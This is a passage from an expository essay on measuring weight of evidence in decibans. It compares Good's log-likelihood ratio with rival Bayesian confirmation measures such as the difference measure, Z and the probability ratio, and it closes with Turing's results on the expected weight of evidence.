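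If E is impossible on both hypotheses, observing it rules out both, and the weight is undefined because the ratio is 0/0. The total weight is also undefined when one piece of evidence refutes H′ and another refutes H, because it would require adding plus infinity to minus infinity. Nor is the weight of F given E defined if E has already refuted one of the hypotheses, because the calculation would condition on something with probability zero, which Good's rules forbid.

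The weight can usually be defined for continuous measurements too, even though most hypotheses give zero probability to a length of exactly 2 metres. We compare the probabilities that the length falls in a narrow interval around 2 metres. As the interval shrinks, both probabilities go to zero, but their ratio usually approaches a definite value, the ratio of the two probability densities. The weight is the logarithm of that ratio.

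### Is the logarithm cosmetic?

A sceptic may accept all this and still regard the logarithm as a matter of presentation. The raw ratio ranks evidence in the same order and has a neutral point at 1, and equally strong evidence for the opposite hypothesis has the reciprocal ratio. Multiplying the prior odds by the raw ratio also gives the same final odds as adding logarithms.

A measure can also have a meaningful sign without a logarithm. MYCIN, a 1970s expert system for diagnosing infections, scored evidence with "certainty factors" between −1 and 1. In the original definition, a positive factor gave the fraction of the distance from the current probability up to 1 that the evidence covered, and a negative factor gave the fraction of the distance down to 0. Heckerman (2013), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, showed that under this definition the final probability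 depended on the order of the evidence. Starting from a probability of 0.4, a factor of 0.7 followed by one of −0.5 gives 0.41, while the reverse order gives 0.76. Heckerman proposed several replacements, including (x − 1)/(x + 1), where x is the likelihood ratio. This is Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure, and like the weight of evidence, it is zero for irrelevant evidence and changes sign when the hypotheses are swapped. The order of the evidence no longer matters, but two values a and b combine to (a + b)/(1 + ab) instead of adding.

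The three scales give the same ranking but different values for how much each witness contributes. In the table, we assume that Ben saw the car himself.

| Evidence that the car was green | Likelihood ratio | (x − 1)/(x + 1) | Weight (db) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann's report | 4 | 0.60 | 6.0 |
| Ann's and Ben's reports | 16 | 0.88 | 12.0 |

Ben's report adds 12 to the raw ratio, four times as much as Ann's. On the bounded scale it adds 0.28, less than half as much as hers. In decibans both reports add the same amount, as one would expect from equally reliable witnesses.

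The sceptic can recover this equality from the raw ratio by dividing instead of subtracting, since each report multiplies the ratio by 4. To that extent the logarithm is a notation that shows equal factors as equal distances. But the reply depends on treating equal factors as equal amounts of evidence, and the ranking alone gives no reason to do that. Someone who believes that only the ranking has meaning cannot choose between the three columns, and so cannot say whether Ben's report added as much as Ann's.

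Many philosophers treat confirmation measures as equivalent if they produce the same ranking. Vassend (2017), in *Confirmation and the ordinal equivalence thesis*, argues that this view leaves us unable to determine whether evidence favours one hypothesis substantially or only slightly, and that it undermines conclusions drawn from a measure's average value, even when the conclusion is only that one thing ranks above another.

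A choice between two tests illustrates the second drawback. An investigator can either question another independent witness like Ann or look for paint at the scene. The paint test finds green traces 10% of the time if the car was green and 0.1% of the time if it was blue. Finding traces would give a factor of 100, or +20 db, and finding none would give a factor of 0.90, or −0.5 db. If the car was green, the average likelihood ratio is 3.25 for the witness and 10.8 for the paint test, but the average weight is 3.6 db for the witness and 1.6 db for the paint test. Individual results rank in the same order on both scales, but which test is better on average depends on the scale.

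Additivity is a reason to prefer the average weight. If the investigator repeated each test many times, with independent results, the total weight would be roughly the number of repetitions times the average. The average ratio for the paint test comes mostly from the one occasion in ten when traces turn up. The choice between the scales can therefore have consequences, though average weight may not be the right guide for every decision.

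### Vassend's interval-scale argument

The dispute is about which kind of scale a measure of confirmation provides. *On measurement scales neither ordinal nor interval* explains the usual classification. An ordinal scale gives only a rank order, like the options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" on a questionnaire. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, so a rise of one degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature wherever it starts.

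Vassend (2015), in *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity*, argues that if a confirmation measure is to be at least an interval scale, it must meet certain further conditions, which together entail the log-likelihood ratio. Vassend concludes that no other measure is a good candidate for an interval scale.

The further conditions matter because the wish for an interval scale does not by itself select a measure. Good conceded that both the difference measure, P(H|E) − P(H), and the logarithm of P(H|E)/P(H) satisfy the general form of additivity. If E raises the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.8 and F then raises it to 0.9, the differences of 0.3 and 0.1 add up to the total rise of 0.4. Heckerman's axioms show what else is needed. The following conditions, together with the demand for an interval scale, are enough to reach Vassend's conclusion, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject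 the demand or at least one of the conditions.

- *Updating.* The initial probability of H and the strength of the evidence together determine the final probability, which varies continuously and rises with each of them.
- *Combination.* The strength of E and F together depends only on the strength of E and the strength of F given E, again continuously and rising with each.
- *Independence.* If E and F are independent given H and also given its denial, then F has the same strength whether or not we already know E.

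Heckerman derives from updating and combination that the strength of evidence, suitably rescaled, is the final probability minus the initial probability, with both measured on some unknown scale. Independence determines that scale. A report like Ben's raises the log-odds by 6.0 db from any starting point. If it must also raise the probability by the same amount on the unknown scale from any starting point, that scale must be the log-odds, up to a choice of zero and unit. The strength of evidence therefore depends only on the likelihood ratio. This does not rule out the raw ratio or the bounded scale, since both rank evidence correctly. Requiring an interval scale does rule them out, if we accept that each further independent report of equal quality adds an equal amount. Giving irrelevant evidence a value of zero then leaves only the unit to choose.

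A critic could reject the interval scale and use measures of confirmation only for rankings, but would then face the problems Vassend describes. Vassend admits that accepting the interval scale also has a drawback, since it seems to imply that people's beliefs have a very fine-grained quantitative structure. If three newspaper stories support a theory to different degrees, few of us could tell whether the first story's support exceeds the second's by exactly as much as the second's exceeds the third's. Vassend suggests that the requirement is conditional, as other Bayesian norms may be.

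A more technical objection is that continuity assumes probabilities and strengths can take any value in a range, whereas a problem about a particular urn or hat of dice may allow only a limited number of values. Other measures may then satisfy the same equations, as with the scores 0, 1, 5 and 6. A defender can answer that a measure of evidence should work for all problems, not only the one at hand, but this adds a requirement.

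The independence condition does the most to exclude rival measures. *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications* (Fitelson 2022, first published in 2001) similarly starts from ideas in Peirce and argues that natural constraints on independent evidence rule out all but a very small class of measures. Supporters of the difference measure have a principled reason to reject the condition. Ann's report raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.80, but it raises 0.90 only to 0.97. If confirmation is the amount by which evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis, then the same independent report confirms less when the hypothesis is already probable, and a measure that gives it 6.0 db in both cases misses this difference.

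## Why use the likelihood ratio rather than the change in probability?

Suppose 9% of the patients at a clinic have malaria, and a blood test is positive for 91% of those who have it and 1% of those who do not. If a patient tests positive, the probability that she has malaria (H₁) rises from 0.09 to 0.9. Let H₂ be the hypothesis that she has malaria and that her one ticket will also win a raffle with a thousand tickets. The test has nothing to do with the raffle, so the probability of H₂ rises from 0.00009 to 0.0009. The leading measures of confirmation give very different results for these four probabilities, which come from an example by the philosopher Branden Fitelson.

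The difference measure is the final probability minus the initial one, P(H|E) − P(H). The probability-ratio measure is log[P(H|E)/P(H)]. A third rival is the relative distance measure Z, which the philosophers Vincenzo Crupi and Katya Tentori defend. If E raises the probability of H, Z is the fraction of the remaining distance to certainty that E covers:

Z = [P(H|E) − P(H)] / [1 − P(H)]

If E lowers the probability, the denominator is P(H) instead, so that Z runs from −1 for refutation to +1 for proof.

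| Measure | Malaria (H₁) | Malaria and the raffle (H₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.81 | 0.00081 |
| Probability ratio | 10 (10.0 db) | 10 (10.0 db) |
| Z | 0.89 | 0.00081 |
| Weight of evidence, W(H:E) | 19.6 db | 10.0 db |

The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which the odds change, and we can split it into two parts:

W(H:E) = log[P(H|E)/P(H)] + log[P(not-H)/P(not-H|E)]

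The first part is the probability-ratio measure, which is 10 db for both hypotheses. The second part measures how far the probability of the hypothesis's denial has fallen. The probability that the patient does not have malaria drops from 0.91 to 0.1, which adds 9.6 db. The denial of H₂ was almost certain before the test and still is, so the second part adds almost nothing for H₂.

The dispute is about how strongly evidence supports a single hypothesis, so the rival measures are alternatives to W(H:E) rather than to W(H/H′:E). If we compare H₁ with H₂, the weight is zero, because a positive test has a probability of 0.91 under either hypothesis. In general, W(H/H′:E) equals the probability-ratio measure for H minus the same measure for H′.

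### Good's objection to equal steps

Good objected that the difference measure gives very different changes the same score. Raising a probability from 1/2 to 3/4 and raising it from 3/4 to 1 both score 1/4, although only the second proves the hypothesis. In weight of evidence, the first change is 4.8 db and the second is infinite. Good also pointed out that adding 1/4 to a probability of 0.9 would give 1.15, which is impossible. He thought a similar objection applied to the probability ratio. Multiplying by 1.5 raises 1/2 to 3/4 and 2/3 to 1, and it would raise 0.9 to 1.35.

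The difference measure limits how much a probable hypothesis can be confirmed, because its probability cannot rise above 1. This is the weaker part of the objection, since we still measure water in litres even though a nearly full glass cannot hold another quarter of a litre. The stronger part concerns proof. Proving a hypothesis that already had a probability of 3/4 raises its probability by only 0.25, so on the difference measure it is confirmed less than a hypothesis raised from 0.2 to 0.5. A supporter of the measure can accept this because there was less left to confirm, but must then give up the idea that proof is the strongest support a hypothesis can have.

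### Good's derivation

Good also had a positive argument for the likelihood ratio. It has two premises:

1. The weight of evidence depends only on P(E|H) and P(E|not-H).
2. The final probability of H depends only on the weight of evidence and the initial probability.

It is simplest to add that, from the same initial probability, more weight gives a higher final probability. Write x for the initial probability and r for the likelihood ratio. Bayes's theorem then gives

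P(H|E) = xr / (xr + 1 − x)

The two likelihoods enter this formula only through their ratio. Suppose one piece of evidence has likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2, and another has 0.04 and 0.01. Both ratios are 4, so both pieces of evidence produce the same final probability from any starting point. Evidence with greater weight must produce a higher final probability from the same starting point, so these two pieces have equal weight, and evidence with a larger ratio has greater weight. The weight of evidence is therefore an increasing function of the likelihood ratio, and the requirement that weights add makes that function the logarithm.

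Both premises are necessary. The likelihood difference, P(E|H) − P(E|not-H), satisfies the first but violates the second. It is 0.6 both for likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2 and for likelihoods of 0.61 and 0.01, but from even odds the first pair leads to a final probability of 0.80 and the second to 0.98.

The difference measure satisfies the second premise, since adding it to the initial probability gives the final one. It violates the first, because evidence with the same two likelihoods raises a probability of 0.5 by more than it raises one of 0.9. The case against the difference measure therefore depends entirely on the first premise, which Good defended by saying that he could not see what else could be relevant. Supporters of the difference measure think that the initial probability is relevant, so the derivation begs the question against them.

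The premise has some appeal of its own in Good's courtroom setting. An expert on bloodstains can tell the jury how probable the findings are if the accused is guilty and how probable they are if the accused is innocent. If the strength of this evidence also depended on the initial probability of guilt, the expert could not state it without taking a view on the rest of the case. This is a reason to want a measure that satisfies the premise, but it doesn't show that every good measure must.

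### One condition for each measure

A theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy helps show what each side has to assume. It starts from two assumptions that all four measures satisfy. One is that confirmation depends only on the probabilities of H, E and their combinations. The other is that evidence confirms a given hypothesis more when it leads to a higher final probability for that hypothesis. Adding any one of three further conditions selects a measure, up to rescalings that preserve the ranking.

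- *Disjunction* selects the difference measure. If H and H′ cannot both be true, then E confirms "H or H′" more than it confirms H exactly when E raises the probability of H′.
- *The law of likelihood* selects the probability ratio. E confirms H more than it confirms H′ exactly when P(E|H) is greater than P(E|H′).
- *Modularity* selects the likelihood ratio. If E and F are independent given H and also given its denial, then E confirms H equally strongly whether or not we already know F.

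The law of likelihood doesn't lead to the likelihood ratio, because the probability ratio already ranks hypotheses by their likelihoods alone when the evidence is fixed. This follows from the fact that P(H|E)/P(H) equals P(E|H)/P(E). W(H:E) also depends on how probable the evidence is if each hypothesis is false.

The argument from interval scales relied mainly on modularity, an independence condition that also supports using the likelihood ratio. Suppose that we learn F before E. This can change the probability of H, but the independence keeps P(E|H) and P(E|not-H) the same. Modularity requires E to have the same strength before and after this change. Since F could have moved the probability of H to any other value, the strength of E cannot depend on that probability. It can depend only on the two likelihoods, which was Good's first premise. The assumption about final probabilities then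 implies that strength increases with the likelihood ratio, because the final probability increases with that ratio from any given starting point.

The example of Ann and Ben, who each saw a car that was either green or blue, shows how the other measures violate the condition. Each witness gets the colour right 80% of the time, and the two colours are equally probable before either witness reports. The table gives the strength of Ann's report that the car was green, first when she reports before Ben and then when Ben has already said it was green.

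| Measure of Ann's report | Before Ben's (0.50 to 0.80) | After Ben's (0.80 to 0.94) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Probability ratio | 2.0 db | 0.7 db |
| Z | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Weight of evidence | 6.0 db | 6.0 db |

This gives Good's conclusion a better foundation, because we can derive the irrelevance of the initial probability from a claim about independent evidence instead of simply asserting it. But the disjunction condition also has some appeal. Suppose that new evidence raises the probability that the butler is guilty from 0.1 to 0.5, raises the cook's from 0.3 to 0.31 and lowers the gardener's from 0.6 to 0.19. The evidence strongly incriminates the butler and slightly incriminates the cook, so one might expect it to confirm "the butler or the cook" more than "the butler". It does on the difference measure, by 0.41 to 0.40. The weight of evidence, however, is 8.1 db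 for "the butler or the cook" and 9.5 db for the butler alone. A defender of the weight can answer that the evidence hardly bears on the cook, so adding the cook to the hypothesis makes the evidence support it less strongly. Given the two starting assumptions, no measure can satisfy both disjunction and modularity.

### Arguments that depend on the choice

Fitelson (1999), in *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation*, examined seven well-known arguments in confirmation theory and found that each is valid for some of the measures philosophers use and invalid for others. Such arguments are incomplete because they depend on an unstated choice of measure.

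One group of them concerns irrelevant conjunctions like the raffle. A blood test raises the probability of "malaria and a winning ticket", although it seems wrong that it should confirm a hypothesis about a raffle. A common Bayesian reply is that the test confirms the conjunction, but less than it confirms malaria alone. The difference measure, Z and the weight of evidence are all lower for the conjunction, as this reply requires, but the probability ratio is 10 for both hypotheses.

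The "grue" paradox divides the measures in the same way. An emerald is grue if it is green and examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before then. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both entail that the emeralds examined so far are green. *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support* (Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez, 2007) says that a solution by the philosopher Elliott Sober requires that, of two hypotheses that entail the evidence, the initially more probable one receives more confirmation. The difference measure, Z and the weight of evidence meet this requirement. The probability ratio does not, because it equals 1/P(E) for any hypothesis that entails E, and so gives "all emeralds are grue" as much confirmation as "all emeralds are green".

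The difference measure, Z and the weight of evidence agree in these two cases, so there is no need to choose between them. The encyclopedia discusses several other results that hold for all three. But the measures do not always agree, as the examples of the witnesses and the butler show.

### Symmetry tests

Eells and Fitelson tried to rule out some measures of support using simple examples that do not presuppose any measure. Suppose someone draws a card from a standard deck. Learning that it is the seven of spades proves that it is black, but learning that it is not the seven of spades is almost no evidence about its colour. So evidence can support a hypothesis much more strongly than its absence would count against it. The example also shows that support need not be equally strong in both directions, since learning that the card is black is only weak evidence that it is the seven of spades.

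The table applies several measures to the deck. It includes one that the philosopher David Christensen proposed, P(H|E) − P(H|not-E).

| Measure | Seven of spades, as evidence for black | Not the seven of spades, as evidence for black | Black, as evidence for the seven of spades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | +0.50 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| Christensen's measure | +0.51 | −0.51 | +0.04 |
| Probability ratio | +3.0 db | −0.1 db | +3.0 db |
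| Z | +1 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Weight of evidence | infinite | −0.2 db | +3.1 db |

Christensen's measure fails because it always gives E and not-E equal and opposite values. The probability ratio fails because it always stays the same when evidence and hypothesis are swapped. Eells and Fitelson note that the examples don't depend on certainty, since the judgments would be the same if a reliable but fallible assistant reported the card.

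They also favoured a third requirement, that E should count for H exactly as much as it counts against the denial of H. Their argument, which was not conclusive, was that any credence one hypothesis gains must come from the other. The probability ratio fails this test too, giving +3.0 db for black and minus infinity for red. Of the five measures that Eells and Fitelson compared, only the difference measure and the log-likelihood ratio passed every test. Z was not among the five, but it would also have passed. The tests therefore rule out several competitors but do not help us choose between the difference measure and the weight of evidence.

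### The case for Z

Crupi and colleagues argue that if inductive logic extends deductive logic, any proof should count as stronger confirmation than any evidence that falls short of proof, and any refutation as stronger disconfirmation than anything less. Of the eight measures they compared, only Kemeny and Oppenheim's meets this condition. It ranks evidence in the same order as the likelihood ratio.

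The other seven fail because the score they give to a proof, a refutation or both depends on the initial probabilities. The obvious repair is to divide each measure by the value it would take if E proved H or, when E is evidence against H, by the value it would take if E refuted H. Crupi and colleagues found that this turns all seven measures into the same one, Z, which shows that Z is not an arbitrary formula.

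Crupi and colleagues' argument for preferring Z to the likelihood ratio relies on another feature of deduction, that refutation is always mutual but proof is not. "Ace" rules out "face card" and vice versa, whereas "jack" entails "face card" but "face card" does not entail "jack". They conclude that disconfirmation should be mutual too, even when it is inconclusive. The encyclopedia gives a matching theorem. Given the same two starting assumptions, Z and its rescalings are the only measures on which H disconfirms E as strongly as E disconfirms H, and on which, whenever E confirms H, it does so as strongly as the denial of H confirms the denial of E.

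To test the idea, they imagine two devices that each examine a card and are right 95% of the time. One reports whether the card is an ace, and the other reports whether it is a face card. They see no reason why "the first device reports an ace" should count against "the second device reports a face card" more or less than the reverse. Z is −0.47 in both directions, but the weight of evidence is −3.4 db in one and −3.0 db in the other.

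That asymmetry is real, but it is only about 0.4 db. Good considered one deciban about the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive, so intuition about the example can hardly count against the weight of evidence. The asymmetry is much larger when the initial probabilities are far apart. Suppose that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.9, a test result 0.1, and the two together 0.045. The result halves the probability of the hypothesis, from 0.9 to 0.45, and the hypothesis halves the probability of the result, from 0.1 to 0.05. Z is −0.5 both times, while the weights are −10.4 and −3.2 db. The first change makes a very probable hypothesis slightly less likely than not, while the second makes an improbable result somewhat more improbable. It is at least as natural to call the first effect stronger as to call the two equal.

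Z's definition, which is the same as that of MYCIN's original certainty factors, also has an awkward consequence. The value of a piece of evidence depends on what came before it, even if the pieces are independent. Ann's report counts for more after Ben's than before it, because it then covers a larger share of the smaller distance left to certainty. Someone who wants equally reliable witnesses to count equally will not accept this.

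### Zalabardo's cases and Roche's replies

In 2009 the philosopher José Zalabardo defended the likelihood ratio with a pair of cases borrowed from George Schlesinger. In one, inspectors find a flaw in an aircraft that raises the probability of a crash from one in a billion to one in a hundred. In the other, bad weather raises a soldier's risk of dying in a glider landing from 26% to 27%. Zalabardo thought that the inspection clearly confirms a crash more than the weather confirms a death. The difference measure is about 0.01 in both cases, but the weight of evidence is 70 db for the inspection and 0.2 db for the weather.

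Zalabardo argued against the probability ratio with an example about medical symptoms. Suppose wheezing is as common among people with asthma as weight loss is among people with lung cancer, but rarer among people without asthma than weight loss is among people without lung cancer. He held that wheezing must then confirm asthma more than weight loss confirms lung cancer. The likelihood ratio always gives this result, but the probability ratio may not, because it also depends on how common each disease is.

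Roche, in *Confirmation, increase in probability, and partial discrimination*, answers both arguments with counterexamples. In a modified version of Schlesinger's pair, the aircraft case is unchanged, but the weather raises the soldier's risk of death from 1% to 99%. The weather seems to confirm the soldier's death far more than the flaw confirms a crash. The difference measure gives the same ordering, with 0.98 for the soldier and 0.01 for the aircraft, but the weight of evidence gives the opposite one, with 40 db for the soldier and 70 db for the aircraft.

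For the medical argument, Roche constructs two pieces of evidence, each certain if its hypothesis is true. The first has a likelihood ratio of 200,000 and raises the probability of its hypothesis from 0.99 to nearly 1. The second has a ratio of 100,000 and raises the probability of its hypothesis from about 0.05 to nearly 1. By Zalabardo's principle, the first confirms more, even though the second makes an improbable hypothesis nearly certain.

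David Glass and Mark McCartney saw a similar tension within Zalabardo's argument and replaced the principle with a weaker one, which compares only hypotheses that share the same evidence. Roche, in *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure*, finds a small, easily repaired gap in their version: the likelihood ratio is zero for any hypothesis that the evidence refutes, whatever the false-positive rate. His main objection concerns their aim of measuring how much evidence increases the probability of a hypothesis. He distinguishes four ways of making this precise, each in terms of the distance between P(H|E) and some other probability of H, and argues that the likelihood ratio is inadequate on all four.

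Roche does not reject the likelihood ratio, but he thinks it measures something else, which he calls partial discrimination. An ideal test for a disease is always positive when the disease is present and never when it is absent. A test that never misses the disease is closer to this ideal if it gives a false positive one time in twenty rather than one time in ten, however common the disease is. The likelihood ratio measures how close a result comes to the ideal.

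The weight of evidence is exactly the increase in log-odds, so a defender of Good can reject the charge that it fails to measure an increase. Roche's counterexamples are persuasive if we compare probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.99 and 0.999999 are almost equal. On the log-odds scale they are 40 db apart, and someone who must plan for the remaining risk has good reason to care about the difference. But the choice of scale is part of the dispute, so this reply answers the charge without refuting the other side.

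### Experiments on people's judgments

Because so many of the arguments rest on intuition, it helps to know what people's intuitions are. Crupi and colleagues compared the measures using data from an experiment with 26 participants. Each participant saw two urns. Urn A held 30 black and 10 white balls, and urn B held 15 black and 25 white. The experimenters secretly chose one urn at random and drew ten balls from it without replacement. After each draw, the participant judged how strongly the result counted for or against each urn.

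On the first draw, a black ball has a probability of 0.75 if the urn is A and 0.375 if it is B, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Drawing one raises the probability of urn A from 0.50 to 0.67. The researchers calculated each measure for all ten draws and correlated the values with each participant's ratings. The table gives some of the average correlations.

| Predictor | Judgments about urn A | Judgments about urn B |
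|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.756 | 0.775 |
| Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure | 0.740 | 0.754 |
| Likelihood difference | 0.730 | 0.745 |
| Probability ratio | 0.619 | 0.557 |
| Difference measure | 0.573 | 0.589 |
| Final probability | 0.488 | 0.508 |

The final probability was the worst predictor of participants' judgments of a draw's impact, so they could separate that impact from how probable each urn had become. The difference measure did little better. Z predicted slightly better than Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure overall, and better for 18 of the 26 participants, but the gap was statistically unclear for urn A and borderline for urn B.

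The experiment gives stronger evidence against the difference measure than for Z. When the initial probability is 1/2, Z and Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure have the same value, which is 1/3 for a first black ball. They differ only after draws have moved the probability away from 1/2, so ten draws do limited work in separating them. Correlations also depend on a measure's scale, not just its ranking. The researchers tested the likelihood ratio on Kemeny and Oppenheim's bounded scale, not in decibans, so the results do not show whether people's judgments add up as Good hoped. Later psychologists have kept the bounded version, including Mangiarulo, Pighin and colleagues (2021), who use it to model how people judge the impact of evidence.

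Other experiments suggest that no formula containing only the probabilities involving E and H can describe people's judgments of confirmation exactly. Tentori, Crupi and Osherson (2007), in *Determinants of confirmation*, found that these judgments sometimes depend on more than those probabilities. In *Second-order probability affects hypothesis confirmation*, they report evidence that this is true even when the subject matter stays the same, because uncertainty about the probabilities themselves also affects the judgments. Such a formula could still be the right standard for correcting people's judgments, just as arithmetic is the standard for mental calculation.

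### The probability ratio and relative belief

The probability ratio has fared worst so far. The encyclopedia reports a near consensus against it, though it still has defenders. Peter Milne, for example, argued in 1996 that it is the only measure that meets a set of formal conditions. By the classification theorem, anyone who argues for the probability ratio in this way and accepts the two starting assumptions must also accept the law of likelihood as a rule for comparing degrees of confirmation. Someone who thinks that the blood test confirms malaria more than it confirms "malaria and a winning ticket" will reject that rule, because the two hypotheses have the same likelihood.

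In statistics, the ratio of final to initial probability is the basis of a method that Michael Evans calls relative belief. Evans and Zheng (2026), in *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief*, start from the principle that data are evidence for a statement if they raise its probability and evidence against it if they lower it. They apply this principle to physics experiments that look for new particles against a background of other events. They calculate the ratio for each possible value of the average number of new particles, and call the set of values with a ratio above 1 the plausible region.

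Evans and Zheng suggest measuring the strength of evidence by the final probability of the statement rather than by the size of the ratio. This separates the malaria hypotheses, which have the same ratio but final probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0009. It also brings firmness back into the measurement of evidence, where Good did not want it. If data raise a hypothesis's probability from 0.94 to 0.95, they count as strong evidence for it under relative belief, although they contributed only 0.8 db.

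Evans and Zheng also criticise the use of likelihood ratios as a universal scale of evidence. In a version of their example, one hypothesis gives outcome 1 a probability of 0.999 and outcome 2 a probability of 0.001, while its rival gives each outcome 0.5. Outcome 2 favours the rival by a factor of 500, and outcome 1 favours the first hypothesis by a factor of only about 2. Yet if we always choose the better-supported hypothesis, we are right 99.9% of the time when the first hypothesis is true and only half the time when the rival is. They think these rates suggest the opposite of what the ratios do.

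If we run a thousand trials under each hypothesis, outcome 2 occurs 501 times on average, and the rival is true in 500 of these. Outcome 1 occurs 1,499 times, and the first hypothesis is true in 999 of these. So outcome 2 is near-conclusive evidence for the rival, while outcome 1 is only weak evidence for the first hypothesis, as the likelihood ratios indicate. The rates of 99.9% and 50% instead measure how often the rule succeeds under each hypothesis, before anyone knows the outcome.

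### Pluralism

James Joyce has argued since 1999 that the measures are not rivals. Hájek and Joyce (2008), in a handbook chapter on confirmation, describe a town with 990 Baptists, 2 Catholics and 8 Buddhists. Ellen is a randomly chosen citizen, and the hypothesis is that she is not a Buddhist. Learning that she is a Baptist would make the hypothesis certain, as would learning that she is a Catholic, so either discovery would raise its probability by 0.008.

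Christensen's measure gives a different result. If Ellen is not a Baptist, the probability that she is not a Buddhist falls to 0.2, so the measure is 0.8 for "Baptist". If she is not a Catholic, the probability is still 0.992, so the measure is 0.008 for "Catholic". Hájek and Joyce see no conflict between the two measures. The difference measure describes how much learning a fact would add to our total evidence, while Christensen's describes how much our present confidence depends on whether the fact is true. Our confidence that Ellen is not a Buddhist depends heavily on the probability that she is a Baptist.

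Pluralism explains why the counterexamples on each side are convincing, but Fitelson's problem remains, because an argument that uses one measure in its premises and another in its conclusion is still invalid. Some measures also suit a given purpose better than others. The laboratory that makes the malaria test can report that a positive result has a weight of evidence of 19.6 db without knowing which clinic will use it. If only 1% of the patients at another clinic have malaria, the weight of evidence there is still 19.6 db, but a positive result raises the probability to 0.48, an increase of 0.47 compared with 0.81 at the first clinic. A doctor who wants to tell a patient how much the result has changed her chance of having malaria also needs the initial probability, and for that purpose the difference is more informative.

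## How often will the measure favour the false hypothesis?

The blood test for malaria is positive for 1% of people who do not have the disease, and each of these results favours the false hypothesis by 19.6 db, a factor of 91. The measure is still correct, because a positive result is 91 times as probable with malaria as without it. But a measure of evidence would be of little use if it often favoured the false hypothesis.

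Before any data arrive, we can prove limits on how often the measure will favour the false hypothesis. The proofs assume two simple hypotheses, one of which is true. Turing found most of these results in 1940 or 1941.

### The average factor for a false hypothesis

Suppose that H is true and H′ is false, and that an experiment has possible outcomes E₁, E₂ and so on. Outcome Eᵢ gives a factor of P(Eᵢ|H′)/P(Eᵢ|H) in favour of H′. To find the expected factor, which is its average over many repetitions, we multiply each factor by the probability of its outcome and add the results. Since H is true, that probability is P(Eᵢ|H), which cancels:

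Σ P(Eᵢ|H) × P(Eᵢ|H′)/P(Eᵢ|H) = Σ P(Eᵢ|H′) = 1

The last sum is the total probability of all outcomes under H′, so the expected factor in favour of a false hypothesis is 1. Good checked this theorem of Turing's on a single throw of a fair die. The false hypothesis was that the die was loaded to show a six one time in three. A six gives a factor of 2 for loading and any other face gives a factor of 4/5, so the average is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1/3 + 2/3 = 1. If the die is loaded instead, the average factor for fairness is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 5/4, which is also 1.

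The one exception is when an outcome is possible under H′ but impossible under H. That outcome never occurs when H is true, so it drops out of the sum and the average is less than 1. For example, if a coin is double-headed, every toss gives a factor of 1/2 for the hypothesis that it is fair, so the average is 1/2. The later proofs still hold, because they only require the average to be at most 1.

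The factor in favour of a false hypothesis is usually below 1, so the data usually count against the hypothesis, but the factor is occasionally very large. Good used this skew to the right to explain an apparent paradox in the theorem, which is that the average factor stays at 1, or no evidence at all, however large the experiment. The table shows the skew for ten throws of a fair die.

| Sixes | Factor for the loaded die | Probability with a fair die | Contribution to the average factor |
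|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.162 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.323 | 0.087 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.291 | 0.195 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.155 | 0.260 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 0.054 | 0.228 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 0.013 | 0.137 |
| 6 or more | 26 or more | 0.002 | 0.077 |

The evidence correctly favours the fair die in 78% of runs, but these runs contribute only 0.30 to the average. The other 0.70 comes from the 22% of runs with three or more sixes. With a hundred throws the skew is greater. Only about 2% of runs favour the loaded die, but they contribute about 97% of the average.

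### The expected weight of evidence

Taking logarithms removes the appearance of paradox, because the expected weight of evidence in favour of the truth is never negative. The proof uses Turing's theorem and the fact that ln x is never greater than x − 1. (The line y = x − 1 touches the curve y = ln x at x = 1 and lies above it everywhere else.) Let f be the factor in favour of the false hypothesis. Then ln f ≤ f − 1 for every outcome, so the same holds on average:

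expected value of ln f ≤ (expected value of f) − 1 ≤ 0

The expected weight for the false hypothesis is therefore zero or negative. The expected weight for the true hypothesis is the same number with its sign reversed, so it is zero or positive. Both are zero only if f is 1 for every outcome, in which case the experiment cannot distinguish the hypotheses.

For one throw of the die, the expected weight for the truth is

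- 5/6 × 0.97 − 1/6 × 3.01, or about 0.31 db, if the die is fair, and
- 1/3 × 3.01 − 2/3 × 0.97, or about 0.36 db, if it is loaded.

If the true hypothesis gives the outcomes probabilities pᵢ and the false one gives them probabilities qᵢ, the expected weight is Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the false hypothesis from the true one. It cannot be negative, a result that *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls Gibbs' inequality, after the physicist J. Willard Gibbs, who applied it to statistical mechanics in 1902. Good nevertheless credited Turing with the inequality, because he thought its interest lay in what it means for inference.

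The divergence can change when the two hypotheses are swapped, as the values of 0.31 and 0.36 db show, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Good found that when an experiment has two outcomes, each favouring one hypothesis, the expected weight is larger if the true hypothesis is the one that gives the lower probability to the outcome favouring it. A six favours the loaded die, which shows it only a third of the time, while any other face favours the fair die, which shows one five sixths of the time. The expected weight is therefore larger when the die is loaded.

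Expected weights from independent throws add, so a hundred throws of a fair die give an average of 31 db in its favour. As the number of throws grows, the average weight per throw converges to the divergence. *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality* (2026) concludes from this that the factor for the false hypothesis goes to zero with probability 1. The factor's expected value is still 1, because increasingly rare runs of throws give increasingly large factors.

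Good took the inequality as confirmation that weight of evidence had been defined correctly. This is weak support, because other measures, such as Kemeny and Oppenheim's bounded measure, also never have a negative average in favour of the true hypothesis. The logarithm's advantage is again that its averages add. Turing used expected weights to assess Banburismus in advance.

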